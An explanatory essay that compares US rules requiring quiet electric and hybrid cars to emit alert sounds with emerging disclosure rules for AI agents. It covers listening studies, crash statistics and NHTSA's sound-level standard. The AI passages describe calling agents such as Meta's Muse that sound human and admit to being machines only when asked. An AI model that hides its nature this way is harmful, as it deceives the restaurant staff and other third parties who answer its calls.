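# Requiring machines to make themselves noticeable: quiet electric cars and AI agents

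## How people notice machines, and what a disclosure rule adds

Electric cars, and hybrids running on battery power, make very little noise at low speed. Pedestrians had long used engine noise to tell that a car was near, and blind people depended on it, so governments in the United States, Europe and elsewhere now require these cars to emit an artificial alert sound when they move slowly. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for AI agents, AI systems that take actions to carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Agents now send emails, make phone calls and negotiate, and the person at the other end often cannot tell that they are dealing with a machine. Both sets of rules protect third parties, meaning people whom a machine affects but who neither own it nor chose to use it.

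Blind pedestrians at a junction with traffic lights listen for the surge, the burst of engine noise when the cars alongside them get a green light and pull away. If the car at the front of the queue is a hybrid in electric mode, there may be no surge. One visually impaired respondent in *Experience of Multisensory Environments in Public Space among People with Visual Impairment* called hybrids very dangerous because they can lack this sound, which blind people use to know when to start, to keep in line with the crosswalk and to judge that the street is clear.

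*AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) describes a phone call that Dave Strauss, co-owner of the French restaurant Bouchon Racine in Britain, took in late 2026. The caller sounded like a very realistic human being, but something was slightly off, so Strauss asked whether he was talking to a bot. The voice replied that this was "an AI booking process". Strauss had known that someone or something was calling, but he had no reliable way to tell whether it was a person or a machine.

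### Cues that nobody designed

Engine noise and the flat voice of older phone robots are incidental cues, which are signs of a machine's presence that nobody designed as signals. A trained blind traveller can tell from traffic sound how many vehicles are near, how fast they are moving, whether they are speeding up or slowing down, and whether they are approaching, moving away or running parallel. This list comes from Braille Monitor's *Enhancing Pedestrian Safety* (2009), an appeal for legislation by blind campaigners, but US government researchers describe the same uses.

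Sighted people use the sound too, mostly to decide where to look. The National Federation of the Blind, a US membership organisation, points out that schoolchildren learn to "stop, look, and listen". In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival* of self-driving vehicles, participants relied on sound most in back streets, and one described a badly placed village crossing where people judge mainly by the noise whether it is safe to go. Electric scooters are also quiet, and Walton, Torija and colleagues (2025) address the same concern about them in *Evaluation of auditory alerting systems for safe electric scooter operations*.

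*Auditory Detectability of Hybrid Electric Vehicles by Pedestrians who are Blind* (Garay-Vega, Pollard and colleagues, 2011) describes a listening test for the US government that shows how accidental these cues are. Through headphones, 48 legally blind people who regularly cross streets alone heard recordings of two Toyota hybrids in electric mode and two petrol Toyotas. They pressed a key when they heard the car they were waiting for. When the cars approached at a steady 6 mph or backed out of a driveway, listeners heard the petrol cars sooner. When the cars slowed from 20 to 10 mph, as if to turn across the pedestrian's path, they heard the hybrids sooner. Against suburban background noise, listeners missed the slowing petrol Matrix in 35% of trials and the hybrid Prius in 5%. The researchers' likely explanation is a high tone, near 5,000 hertz, from the hybrids' electronics during braking.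 Engineers did not add this tone for pedestrians, and a later model could lose it without anyone noticing.

Voice cues are disappearing too. Better speech synthesis makes an agent more pleasant to use and, as a side effect, removes the cues a listener like Strauss would rely on.

### Who gains from the quiet, and who pays

At first, almost everybody liked quiet cars. The National Federation of the Blind's *Progress on the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act* says that in 2005 its own members liked hybrids partly for their lower noise, until they learned that the cars made no sound they could use. Drivers had more reason to like the quiet. In its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2013), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, took the car industry's decades of work on quieter cars as a sign that buyers value quiet. Toyota had 56 Prius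 owners drive a car fitted with a prototype alert sound, and 68% were dissatisfied. That figure calls for some caution because Toyota was arguing against the proposed rule, and NHTSA objected in *Minimum Sound Requirements for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2016) that Toyota had never stated how loud the sound was. In a Nissan survey that NHTSA preferred, more than 60% of owners of the electric Leaf accepted an added sound of up to 55 decibels.

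Engine noise is what economists call a positive externality, a benefit to people outside the transaction. It helps pedestrians, but they don't pay drivers for it. Once a motor can run without noise, the buyer decides whether to have any, based on price, comfort and fuel, and pedestrians have no say. So the sound disappears even where restoring it would cost far less than the harm it prevents. NHTSA put the equipment at about $30 a car in 2013 and about $74 in the final rule of 2016, but buyers who get nothing for it will not order it even at those prices.

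The Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Report Card* (2013), in which economists at a George Mason University research centre scored the proposed US rule, accepted that this was the regulator's implied theory but gave its account of the problem two points out of five. The economists asked why liability rules or insurance premiums would not push carmakers to fix the problem. A second difficulty is that NHTSA itself expected makers of fully electric cars to add sound without a rule, as Nissan had with the Leaf.

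The liability objection fails for a good part of the harm, because a blind person who stops crossing a certain road, or stops going out alone, is harmed but has no collision to sue over. The Leaf's speaker is a stronger objection, but it is a poor example of what carmakers do without pressure from legislators, because a bill on compulsory speakers had been before Congress since 2008. The externality argument gives a reason to expect too little sound, but it does not prove that every carmaker will supply none.

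AI agents create the same split between the person who benefits and the person who answers the phone. A diner who sends an agent to book a table saves time, and the agent does better if nobody hangs up on it. Strauss told his caller never to ring again. The restaurant has to take the call and, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026), work out whether the system can pass on booking conditions correctly and handle a later change or cancellation. Before Meta launched its agent Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026, talks with the competition regulator led to changes in the product's terms and conditions, but those terms protect Muse's users, not restaurants. The privacy regulator did raise the issue of personal data belonging to people who do not use Muse. Nobody has published figures for the disruption across British hospitality, so for now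 this half of the argument rests on anecdotes and reasoning about incentives.

AI agents that make phone calls can help people who cannot easily phone for themselves. Muse began phoning US businesses for paying subscribers in mid-November 2026. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026) asks whether having an agent call a service on one's behalf might count as a reasonable adjustment, the term in British equality law for a change that lets a disabled person use a service. If staff hang up on every caller that says it is a machine, people who rely on agents to phone for them lose out.

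### Presence and nature

A disclosure rule restores a cue that design has removed. The pedestrian needs a signal that a machine is there and acting (disclosure of presence), whereas Strauss, the restaurateur, needed to be told that he was dealing with a machine rather than a human (disclosure of nature).

An alert sound mainly discloses a car's presence. The US Congress defined it as a sound that lets pedestrians discern the "presence, direction, location, and operation of the vehicle". Congress also wanted people to recognise the sound as a motor vehicle, which discloses something of the car's nature, though the problem with quiet cars was that people didn't notice them, not that they mistook them for something else. In 2016 NHTSA dropped the special tones it had proposed for recognition, reasoning that pedestrians would know a car by where the sound came from and how it moved. An AI notice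 tells people that they are dealing with a machine, and EU law now requires such a notice for many agents that deal with people directly.

The two kinds of ignorance also cause different harms. Someone who doesn't notice a car takes no precautions, while someone who doesn't realize a caller is a machine takes precautions suited to a human. They may trust a promise, make a concession or start an argument because they think the caller is a person.

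A car's presence and position change from second to second, so its alert sound has to run for as long as the car moves slowly, and get louder as it speeds up. Whether a caller is a human or an AI usually stays fixed, so one sentence at the start of the call can disclose it. The same sentence may not be true of every call, however. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) reported that call-centre workers had placed some of Muse's test calls, and a notice on those calls that an AI was on the line would have been false.

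Congress also ruled out any alert sound that a driver or pedestrian must switch on. Strauss found out only because he asked. Under the car standard, telling people only when they ask would not count as disclosure, because it reaches only people who are already suspicious.

Agents can also hide their presence. The booking platform Resy banned bots after agents swarmed the restaurants it lists. A restaurateur looking at a full reservation book hears no voice that might raise suspicion, so a rule about what callers must announce doesn't help.

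### Measuring a signal

To require by law that cars make a sound pedestrians can hear, regulators must be able to measure whether a sound is audible, and that measurement relies mostly on a few ideas from acoustics.

Engineers measure sound level in decibels (dB). Each increase of 10 dB multiplies the sound's power by ten, and most listeners hear that as roughly twice as loud. The ear is less sensitive to low and very high frequencies, so engineers usually apply a correction called A-weighting, which gives those frequencies less weight, and write the result as dB(A). In the test by Garay-Vega and colleagues, a microphone 12 feet away picked up 44.7 dB(A) from the Prius at 6 mph and 53.5 dB(A) from the petrol Matrix. The 8.8 dB difference means the Matrix gave out about 7.6 times as much sound power.

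Sound from a small source spreads over an area that grows with the square of the distance. Twice as far away, a listener receives a quarter of the intensity, which is a drop of about 6 dB. In general, if the level is $L_0$ at distance $r_0$, then at distance $r$ it is

$$L(r) = L_0 - 20\log_{10}(r/r_0).$$

The Prius therefore drops from 44.7 dB(A) at 12 feet to about 38.7 at 24 feet and 32.7 at 48. The Matrix is as loud at about 33 feet as the Prius is at 12, and a car traveling at 6 mph takes about 2.4 seconds to cover the 21 feet between those distances. The formula assumes open space, and walls and parked cars will change the figures.

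Background noise can also mask the sound of an approaching car. Against a quiet background of 31.2 dB(A), listeners missed the Prius in 2% of trials and on average noticed it 37.9 feet away. Against 49.8 dB(A), the level of a moderately noisy suburb, they missed it in 21% of trials and on average noticed it at 20.9 feet, less than the 25.5 feet a driver at 6 mph needs to react and stop. In the same noise, they noticed the petrol-powered Matrix at 40.5 feet. The study tested only four Toyota models, with listeners who sat still and had nothing else to do, and the researchers expected distracted pedestrians to do worse. Petrol cars can also go unheard in louder streets. *Effect of Environmental Noise, Distance and Warning Sound on Pedestrians' Auditory Detectability* cites an experiment in which listeners could not always hear one against 67 dB(A). Alert sounds also add to the noise, and a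 US commentary, *Quiet Cars and the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act*, raised "grave concerns" about hybrids that make noise while idling at signals or moving slowly through car parks.

A single dB(A) total omits how a sound is spread across frequencies, which affects whether people hear it. Even at its nearest, the Prius was 5 dB quieter than the suburban background, yet listeners detected it in about four out of five trials. The ear separates frequencies, so a sound that is quieter than the background overall can still be audible at frequencies where the background is quiet. The Prius's braking tone is a clearer example. The slowing Prius was slightly quieter overall than the slowing Matrix, at 53.0 against 54.2 dB(A), but listeners noticed it at 33.8 feet instead of 12.8. Regulators therefore set levels within one-third octave bands, narrow frequency ranges whose top frequency is about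 26% higher than the bottom one.

### Who owes the notice

No comparable scale exists for a sentence such as "this is an AI booking process". The difficulty is deciding who must make sure that the third party hears it. A car's manufacturer fits the speaker, and the driver does not have to do anything.

An agent works on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Reuters' *Meta Testing a 'Human Concierge' For Its New Personal AI Agent, Muse* (2026) describes Muse as built to send emails, shop and book travel for a person, who is the principal. EU law also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market, as Meta does with Muse. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, for example a debt collector that uses a calling agent bought from a software company. The EU definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so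 a diner who has Muse phone a restaurant to book a table is a principal but not a deployer, and a duty on deployers would not cover that call.

### Four ways to respond to a lost cue

Disclosure is one response among several. The Mercatus economists correctly complained that NHTSA had considered no alternative to a noise standard, though Congress had ordered the agency to set such a standard. A society that has lost a cue can do any of the following.

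1. Make the machine signal. This covers the alert sound and the AI notice. The machine's makers and users bear the cost, and third parties need no equipment.

2. Make the machine avoid people. Automatic braking can spare a pedestrian who never heard the car. An agent can book through a platform that has agreed to deal with it, as Muse can with OpenTable, and leave the restaurant's phone alone. Braking has a gap, though: a blind person who cannot hear the traffic still does not know when to cross, however reliably the cars would stop.

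3. Equip people to detect it. Blind travellers can get more training and cities can improve their crossings; restaurants can buy detection software or teach staff to ask. Garay-Vega and colleagues judged that training and infrastructure help but cannot make up for a car that people cannot hear, and that synthetic sound was the only useful remedy then available. This response also sends the bill to the people who had no say in the purchase.

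4. Accept the risk. Sometimes that is sensible, since a signal costs money and adds noise, and some lost cues harm nobody. It was also the first official answer on hybrids. In April 2009 Braille Monitor reported that US regulators, having no statistics on injuries or deaths caused by hybrids, had indicated that nothing could be done.

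## How quiet cars came to be treated as a hazard, up to 2011

The campaigners had already been asked for casualty figures in about 2004, when a committee of the National Federation of the Blind sought help from the head of a consumer safety group. He asked how many people quiet cars had killed. The committee didn't know, and he replied that it would get nowhere without statistics. The Federation won a federal law about six years later, and for most of that time it had hardly any accident data. It had listening tests and, from 2007, the attention of carmakers, who came to prefer one national rule to many state ones.

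### A test at the kerb

The Federation's convention passed a resolution about quiet cars in July 2003, though several of its leaders doubted that any car could be too quiet to hear. That November Deborah Kent Stein, a blind writer and Federation member, asked a friend to drive his new Toyota Prius past her house while she listened from the kerb. She did not hear him drive to the end of the block, reverse past her and park. In *Belling the Cat* (2011), her history of the campaign, she recalls hearing sparrows, a distant leaf-blower and then the car door opening again, and asking him when he was going to start.

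Asking for an added sound went against the Federation's principles. It had long held that blind people should learn to live in the world as they found it, and it preferred training to changes in the environment. The committee that Stein chaired from 2004 accepted the idea anyway because nobody on it could think of another way to follow a silent car. In *Stop, Look, and Listen*, Stein (2005) listed the options its members had considered, which included a radiator fan that would run in electric mode, a device on the axle that would sound as the wheels turned, and a receiver for blind people to carry. Most of the committee doubted that a receiver could convey as much about several cars at once as traffic sound does. Somebody would also have to pay for the receiver, its users would have to remember to carry it, and sighted cyclists would need one too.

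In November 2006 the Federation held a conference on the problem. Forty people came, but the carmakers it had invited did not. An acoustical engineer noted that laws already set a maximum sound level for vehicles and asked why they should not also set a minimum. This gave the campaign a demand that lawmakers could write into law, while manufacturers could choose what equipment to use.

### How close the car was before anyone heard it

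In the Federation's own 2005 trial, about 25 blind people stood in a hotel car park, waiting to raise a hand when a Prius passed. They were still asking when it would start while it circled them. At the 2006 conference, about thirty listeners generally heard a hybrid Honda Civic approach a junction at around 30 feet but missed the Prius altogether. In an alley, they heard the Prius at about 15 feet. These trials were uncontrolled, but the listeners knew a car was coming, which should have made it easier to hear.

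Lawrence Rosenblum, a psychologist at the University of California, Riverside, ran more careful experiments with a grant from the Federation. In *Are Hybrid Cars Too Quiet?*, Rosenblum and Robart (2009) describe how an experimenter wearing small in-ear microphones stood 10 feet from the path of a Prius and a petrol Honda Accord in a quiet, empty car park. The cars passed at 5 mph, slow enough to keep the Prius in electric mode. Sighted people listened to the recordings through headphones and pressed a button as soon as they could tell whether the car was coming from the left or the right. In a second version, the researchers added the sound of two quiet idling engines. In the last test, blindfolded people stood in the car park itself and could turn their heads.

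| Condition | Petrol car | Prius in electric mode |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings, no added noise | 36 feet away | 11 feet away |
| Recordings with two idling engines | 22 feet away | 1.4 feet past the listener |
| Live, blindfolded | 33.8 feet away | 20 feet away |

With idling engines in the background, listeners on average could not locate the Prius until it had gone by. Rosenblum and Robart did not repeat this noisy condition live. In the recordings without background noise, the Prius had to come 69% closer than the Accord. In the live car park test, it had to come only 41% closer than the petrol car, probably in part because people could move their heads. The university's press release, *Hybrid Cars Are Harder to Hear* (2008), gave a preliminary figure of 40%, while Stein remembers hearing of differences as large as 75%. For a quiet car park, about 40% is the better guide.

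These distances also show when people could tell a car's direction, which is harder than detecting one. Garay-Vega and colleagues asked blind listeners only to detect the car, which helps explain why those listeners noticed a Prius from farther away in quiet surroundings.

Researchers agreed that the problem occurred at low speed but disagreed about the speed at which it ended. Rosenblum thought that tyres and moving air probably made hybrids loud enough above 20 to 25 mph. A Japanese study that Garay-Vega and colleagues summarise found that quiet cars needed to be easier to hear only below about 12 mph. Rosenblum also expected that "only a subtle sound enhancement" would be needed.

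### Why the carmakers came round

In February 2007 a Toyota spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had not known of the issue, and that drivers and pedestrians were responsible for watching out for each other. Two months later the Society of Automotive Engineers invited Stein and a colleague to Detroit. The engineers advised them to stop asking for noise, which the industry had spent decades removing, and ask instead for "usable audible feedback". Some engineers later admitted that there had been near misses when workers moved hybrids between bays during development and testing.

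Federation members meanwhile got bills introduced in several states. Claims Journal (2008) reported that Maryland's Senate had given preliminary approval to a bill requiring state officials to study whether to set a minimum sound level. No state went on to require a sound, but carmakers that sold the same car everywhere had reason to fear a different rule in each state. Stein describes a further worry that some legislature would choose a sound so irritating that the public would turn against all such sounds. Carmakers therefore had their own reasons to want a national rule and to help draft it.

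The campaign found its sponsors in Congress partly by luck. Edolphus Towns, a New York Democrat, had once taught blind people to travel independently. Cliff Stearns, a Florida Republican, hesitated until a hybrid nearly hit him and his wife in a supermarket car park. Their bill of April 2008 called for a two-year study and gave manufacturers two more years to comply. It gained 88 cosponsors but did not receive a hearing. NHTSA's *Quiet Cars Notice of Public Meeting and Request for Comments* (2008) announced a meeting that June to discuss quiet petrol cars as well as hybrids and electric cars. Towns and Stearns reintroduced their bill in January 2009, and John Kerry and Arlen Specter sponsored a Senate version. By the end of the year, 171 House members had signed on to the House bill.

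On 18 May 2010 the Federation, the American Council of the Blind and two carmakers' associations agreed on a revised text. They hoped to attach it to a larger motor safety bill, which Congress was considering after reports of Toyotas accelerating by themselves. The larger bill stalled, so the four groups went back to the separate bill. The Senate passed it unanimously on 9 December, the House passed it a week later by 379 votes to 30, and President Obama signed it on 4 January 2011.

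### What the crash records showed

The National Federation of the Blind's announcement of the May agreement, *Key Stakeholders Agree on Measures to Protect Blind Pedestrians from Silent Cars* (2010), overstated a finding by the federal regulator when it said that hybrid and electric vehicles were "nearly twice as likely" to be in accidents with pedestrians. The regulator had found this only for certain slow manoeuvres.

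The figure came from Hanna (2009), *Incidence of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles*. Hanna compared hybrid Hondas and Toyotas with similar petrol models, using police crash files from twelve states that recorded vehicle identification numbers, which reveal whether a car is a hybrid. Wu, Austin and Chen (2011), *Incidence Rates of Pedestrian and Bicyclist Crashes by Hybrid Electric Passenger Vehicles*, added data from later years and from Kentucky, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wyoming. Neither study had data from California or New York, where hybrids were especially popular.

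Both studies report odds ratios. Take all the hybrids in the crash files and divide the number that hit a pedestrian by the number in other crashes, do the same for petrol cars, and divide the first result by the second. For Wu and colleagues this gives

$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{186/24{,}111}{5{,}699/995{,}301}\approx 1.35.$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The brackets below hold 95% confidence intervals.

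| | Hanna | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| States and years | 12, 2000–2007 | 16, 2000–2008 |
| Hybrids / petrol cars in any crash | 8,387 / 559,703 | 24,297 / 1,001,000 |
| Pedestrian crashes, hybrid / petrol | 77 / 3,578 | 186 / 5,699 |
| Cyclist crashes, hybrid / petrol | 48 / 1,862 | 116 / 3,052 |
| Odds ratio, pedestrians | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) | 1.35 (1.16–1.56) |
| Odds ratio, cyclists | 1.7 (1.3–2.3) | 1.57 (1.30–1.89) |
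| Pedestrians, speed limit 35 mph or less | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| Pedestrians, car going straight | 1.1, not significant | 0.96, not significant |
| Pedestrians, low-speed manoeuvres | 2.1, turns left out | 1.66, turns included |

The well-known finding that hybrids had twice the odds of petrol cars of hitting a pedestrian while slowing, reversing, parking or starting off rests on 17 hybrid crashes. The 2011 odds ratio of 1.66 is not directly comparable, because Wu and colleagues added turns to the group, and turns account for 59 of its 90 hybrid crashes. Without turns, their counts leave 31 pedestrian crashes among 4,581 hybrids and 764 among 159,517 petrol cars, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.4, with a confidence interval from just under 1 to about 2. Most of the increase in odds had therefore disappeared in a sample with nearly three times as many hybrids.

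The difference in turns held up better. Of the hybrids that crashed while turning, 2.20% hit a pedestrian, compared with 1.15% of the petrol cars. This fits poorly with the theory that silence was to blame, because Garay-Vega and colleagues found that blind listeners heard hybrids sooner than petrol cars when the cars slowed as if to turn. The cars in the listening test were mostly newer models, and the braking tone that let listeners hear the hybrids might stop before the car reaches the crossing. This could explain the conflict, but nobody had shown that it did.

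The fairest comparison in either study is between the hybrid and petrol Civics, which share a body. The hybrid's odds ratio for hitting a pedestrian was 1.70 overall and 2.14 in low-speed manoeuvres. The Prius's odds ratio against the Toyota Corolla was 1.16 overall, which could be chance, and 1.54 at low speed. When Wu and colleagues included every make of passenger vehicle, the overall ratio fell to 1.22.

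None of these ratios account for how far the cars were driven. The studies divide pedestrian crashes by all crashes, so a car that is seldom in motorway pile-ups will look more dangerous to pedestrians. If hybrid owners did more of their driving in cities, they would meet more pedestrians, and the ratio would rise even if hybrids were as loud as other cars. The researchers tried to adjust for speed by using the speed limit at the scene, but the larger study lacked that figure for about half the vehicles.

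The pedestrian results give some reason to doubt that city driving explains everything, because it should also have raised the figure for cars going straight, which did not rise. The cyclist results, however, fit a difference in where people drove hybrids at least as well as a difference in sound. Hybrids going straight were more likely to hit cyclists (odds ratio 1.59), and so were hybrids on roads with limits above 35 mph (1.67), where tyre noise should make a silent motor matter little. The second ratio rests on only 17 hybrid crashes.

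Police files also do not record how loud a car was or whether it was running on its battery. Wu and colleagues suggested sound only as a possible explanation for the difference at low speeds. Five years later, NHTSA wrote in its final rule that it "assumes" the difference is mostly due to pedestrians not hearing the cars, and cited listening tests in support. When it estimated the proposed rule's benefits, NHTSA had assumed that adding sound would eliminate the entire difference, and the Mercatus Center objected to that assumption.

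The crash files could not be used to assess the Federation's main concern, because they did not record whether a victim was blind, and most states left out crashes in car parks, where campaigners thought the danger was greatest. Wu and colleagues published nine months after the Act became law, so the only crash data Congress had when it voted were Hanna's 77 pedestrian crashes. The listening tests were stronger evidence. They showed that people heard slow hybrids late, but not how often that led to an injury.

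### What the Act demands

The US Congress's *Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act of 2010* (2011) directs the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes NHTSA, to write a standard requiring new hybrid and electric vehicles to make a sound that lets blind and other pedestrians "reasonably detect" one nearby. Pedestrians must be able to do so at least when the vehicle is holding its speed, accelerating or slowing. The Act does not define "reasonably" or give a decibel figure.

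The Act rules out sounds that someone must switch on, so General Motors' earlier approach would not comply. In Paré, Strickland and colleagues' *Quiet Cars, Pedestrian Safety, and Protection for the Environment* (2011), a panel at the Federation's convention, General Motors' noise expert Douglass Moore said that the company's electric EV1 of the 1990s had let the driver sound an alert to pedestrians. The Chevrolet Volt had a similar feature, and Moore promised that an automatic version would follow.

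The duty applies below the crossover speed, which is the speed at which tyre noise, wind resistance or other factors make a separate alert sound unnecessary. Congress left the regulator to determine that speed and added "if any" in case there was none.

The regulator also has to work out what makes a sound recognisable as a motor vehicle in operation. Being easy to hear is not enough. Kevin Ro of Toyota told the same panel that people in the company's focus groups most easily picked out a sound like an ice-cream van's bells, but it gave them no sense of danger. When Moore played the audience an artificial sound by itself, few people took it for a car. Many more did when he added tyre and wind noise. Moore concluded that a car's ordinary sounds help people recognise it, so testing an alert sound alone in a laboratory could give misleading results.

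Under the sameness requirement, vehicles of the same make and model must carry the same sound or set of sounds. Manufacturers may not give owners any way to disable or change the sound, and manufacturers and dealers may alter it only to fix a defect or a breach of the standard. *Carmakers Agree to Make Electric Cars Noisier* (Valdes-Depena, 2010) compares changing the sound, which owners could not do, to downloading a ringtone. Moore and Ro worried that drivers might cut the wire.

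The campaigners did not get everything they had asked for. In Braille Monitor in 2009, they had called for all new cars to make a sound with frequencies like those of a modern engine, even at a full stop. The Act covered only new hybrids and electric vehicles, not those already on the road. It did not mention stationary cars, and it required a sound recognisable as a vehicle's, but not necessarily like an engine's. It ordered a study of whether petrol cars needed the same rule. The regulator had three years to finish the standard, which would then be phased in, and Stein expected full compliance in 2017.

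### The mobility instructors' doubts

Some instructors who teach blind pedestrians to cross streets thought Congress had addressed the wrong problem. One of them, Sauerburger (2008), called quiet cars "the tip of an iceberg" in *Concerns about quiet car legislation*. She thought crossing methods that depend on hearing traffic had been growing less reliable for some time. Her division of the instructors' professional association passed three resolutions on quiet cars. The latest urged research into the cars' effects on safety, street crossing and finding one's way.

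After the Act passed, Sauerburger complained in *Quiet Cars and the Pedestrian Safety Enhancement Act* that it required no research into what problems quiet cars caused and seemed to assume that a minimum sound would solve them. She also feared that it could make some crossings more dangerous. At a street without signals, a blind person often waits for quiet before crossing. Hundreds of cars humming at traffic lights and in car parks would raise the background noise for blocks around, making an approaching vehicle harder to hear. Sauerburger believed that a rise in background noise was why one pedestrian had failed to hear the truck that killed him in the autumn before she wrote.

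Noise campaigners made a broader version of the argument. Electricity Forum's *Anti-noise activists oppose sounds for EVs* quotes Les Blomberg, founder of the Noise Pollution Clearinghouse, as saying that added sounds do not make cars easier to detect, because traffic noise masks them. The listening tests support only part of this, since people heard a Prius better when there was less background noise but still heard a petrol car sooner when the background noise was the same.

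The Federation replied that the sound need not be loud and should be nothing like a lorry's reversing beep. The Act orders the regulator to consider how the noise would affect the whole community and to consult the Environmental Protection Agency. Sauerburger welcomed this. In July 2011 NHTSA's head, David Strickland, told the Federation's convention that the agency had just sent out a notice to begin studying the environmental effects. Moore suggested setting a maximum sound level as well as a minimum.

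An electric car that hums no louder than the petrol car it replaces cannot make a town noisier, though the town loses the quiet it would have gained without the hum. Sauerburger feared that blind people would end up worse off than before the Act. That fear therefore depends on alert sounds being louder than ordinary engines, or continuing when an engine would be almost silent, as many modern engines are when idling.

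Her request for research was more successful. In *Examining the Impact of 'Quiet' Vehicles* (2011), Emerson, Kim and colleagues had blind participants judge the paths of hybrids and decide when to cross, with and without artificial sounds. With several of the sounds, the participants did as well as with petrol cars. But the researchers warned against choosing a sound only by how soon people detect it, because a blind pedestrian also has to work out where the car is going.

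## How the United States turned "reasonably detect" into sound levels, 2011–2018

NHTSA turned Congress's phrase "reasonably detect" into decibels by working out how far away a pedestrian needs to hear a car, and then how much sound the car must make to carry that far. It chose this method over a possible standard based on the average sound of petrol cars, which researchers drew up at the Volpe Center, the transport department's laboratory in Massachusetts. The American Council of the Blind favoured the petrol-car approach because pedestrians already find their way by those sounds. NHTSA proposed a standard in January 2013 and published the final version, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 141, in December 2016, almost three years after Congress's deadline.

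### The distance at which a pedestrian must hear the car

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the path of a car. The car covers some ground before the driver reacts and some more while it brakes. NHTSA reasoned that the pedestrian should hear the car no later than the point from which the driver could still stop. If the car travels at $v$ metres per second, the driver reacts after $t$ seconds and the brakes slow the car by $a$ metres per second every second, that distance is

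$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The agency used a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5.4 m/s².

| Speed | Travelled while reacting | Travelled while braking | Total | Distance the agency used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.2 m | 0.7 m | 4.9 m | 5 m |
| 20 km/h | 8.3 m | 2.9 m | 11.2 m | 11 m |
| 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 6.4 m | 18.9 m | 19 m |

Both inputs make the stopping distance fairly short. The 1.5 seconds is the average reaction time to a surprise, so many drivers are slower. The braking figure is for a dry road, which the agency chose because most of the pedestrian crashes it had identified happened in clear conditions, and a sound loud enough for wet roads would be louder than necessary most of the time. The 25.5 feet (7.8 metres) that Garay-Vega and colleagues allowed at 6 mph corresponds to a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s². With those values,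 the three distances would be about 8, 18 and 31 metres, and the car would have to be about 4 dB louder at each speed.

Researchers at Western Michigan University objected that the calculation accounts only for the driver's needs. A blind pedestrian has to hear the car, work out where it is going, decide what to do and then start to move. NHTSA replied that the driver's stopping distance was the critical factor, and that its other assumptions left some margin. The objection is reasonable for people choosing a gap in traffic. A car at 10 km/h covers 5 metres in 1.8 seconds, and someone walking at 1.2 metres per second needs almost three seconds to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide. A pedestrian who first hears the car at the minimum distance therefore has time to stay on the kerb, but not to cross ahead of the car.

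### Street noise and the hearing model

How loud a car must be at those distances depends on the background noise. NHTSA set the background at 55 dB(A), about 5 dB above the suburban noise in the test by Garay-Vega and colleagues. It understood that blind pedestrians navigate by sound when the background is at or below that level, and also use other cues when it is louder. It thought that at 60 dB(A) they could no longer reasonably rely on hearing an approaching car. Recorded traffic varies in loudness, which would make results hard to repeat, so the researchers used steady noise filtered to match the mix of frequencies on a typical city street.

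Volpe then used a hearing model developed by the psychologist Brian Moore and colleagues. The model estimates how loud a sound seems in each of many overlapping frequency ranges when background noise partly masks it. If the estimate reaches a set threshold in any range, the sound counts as detectable. Volpe ran the model on one-third octave bands, one at a time, and found the lowest level at which each band would be audible by itself.

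The researchers checked the model by having 52 people listen through headphones to simulations of a car passing at 10 km/h in the standard background. The listeners pressed a button when they heard something that would affect their decision to cross. The researchers had set most of the artificial sounds at the lowest level that the model predicted people would hear in time, about two seconds before the car arrived.

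| Sound | Average warning | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two bands, both set below the predicted threshold | 1.4 s | 3.9 m |
| One band of noise at 2,500 Hz | 2.0 s | 5.6 m |
| One band of noise at 315 Hz | 2.3 s | 6.4 m |
| Recording of a petrol car | 3.1 s | 8.6 m |
| The eight bands proposed in 2013 | 4.3 s | 11.9 m |
| Four bands spread across the range | 4.5 s | 12.5 m |
| Two carmakers' prototype sounds, at their original volume | 5.8 s | 16.1 m |

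Listeners heard most sounds sooner than the model had predicted, though the model was less accurate at high frequencies. Volpe adjusted the threshold to fit their responses, and the adjusted model accounted for 72% of the variation. The four-band sound gave as much warning as the eight-band one and more than the petrol car, although the study included only one recording of a petrol car. The listeners were also expecting a sound and had no other task. Every simulated car travelled at 10 km/h, so the levels for 20 and 30 km/h were calculated.

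### From the pedestrian's ear to the microphone

Other noise would interfere with testing a car from 19 metres away. The standard test, which the Society of Automotive Engineers developed, puts a microphone 2 metres to the side of the car's path and 1.2 metres above the ground, so NHTSA had to convert the level a pedestrian needs at 5, 11 or 19 metres into a level at the microphone. It assumed that sound drops by 4.5 dB the first time the distance doubles and by 6 dB each time after that. The microphone is about 2.3 metres from the sound source, and the pedestrian in the 30 km/h case is about 19.1 metres away, which is three doublings. The conversions for the three speeds are about 6, 12 and 17 dB.

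The results for five of the thirteen bands are below, in dB(A) at the microphone.

| Centre of band | Standing | Reverse | 10 km/h | 20 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 315 Hz | 39 | 42 | 45 | 52 | 56 |
| 500 Hz | 40 | 43 | 46 | 52 | 57 |
| 1,000 Hz | 41 | 44 | 47 | 54 | 58 |
| 2,000 Hz | 39 | 42 | 45 | 51 | 55 |
| 5,000 Hz | 31 | 33 | 36 | 43 | 47 |
| Total for a sound that just meets the four-band minimum | 43–47 | 46–50 | 49–53 | 55–59 | 60–64 |

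The three columns for moving cars are almost identical once the conversions are subtracted. At 1,000 Hz, they are 41, 42 and 41. A standing car also needs 41, with no conversion to subtract, because the agency wanted people to hear it from 2 metres. In effect, the table is one list of hearing thresholds, and the required sound rises with speed only because a faster car must be audible from farther away.

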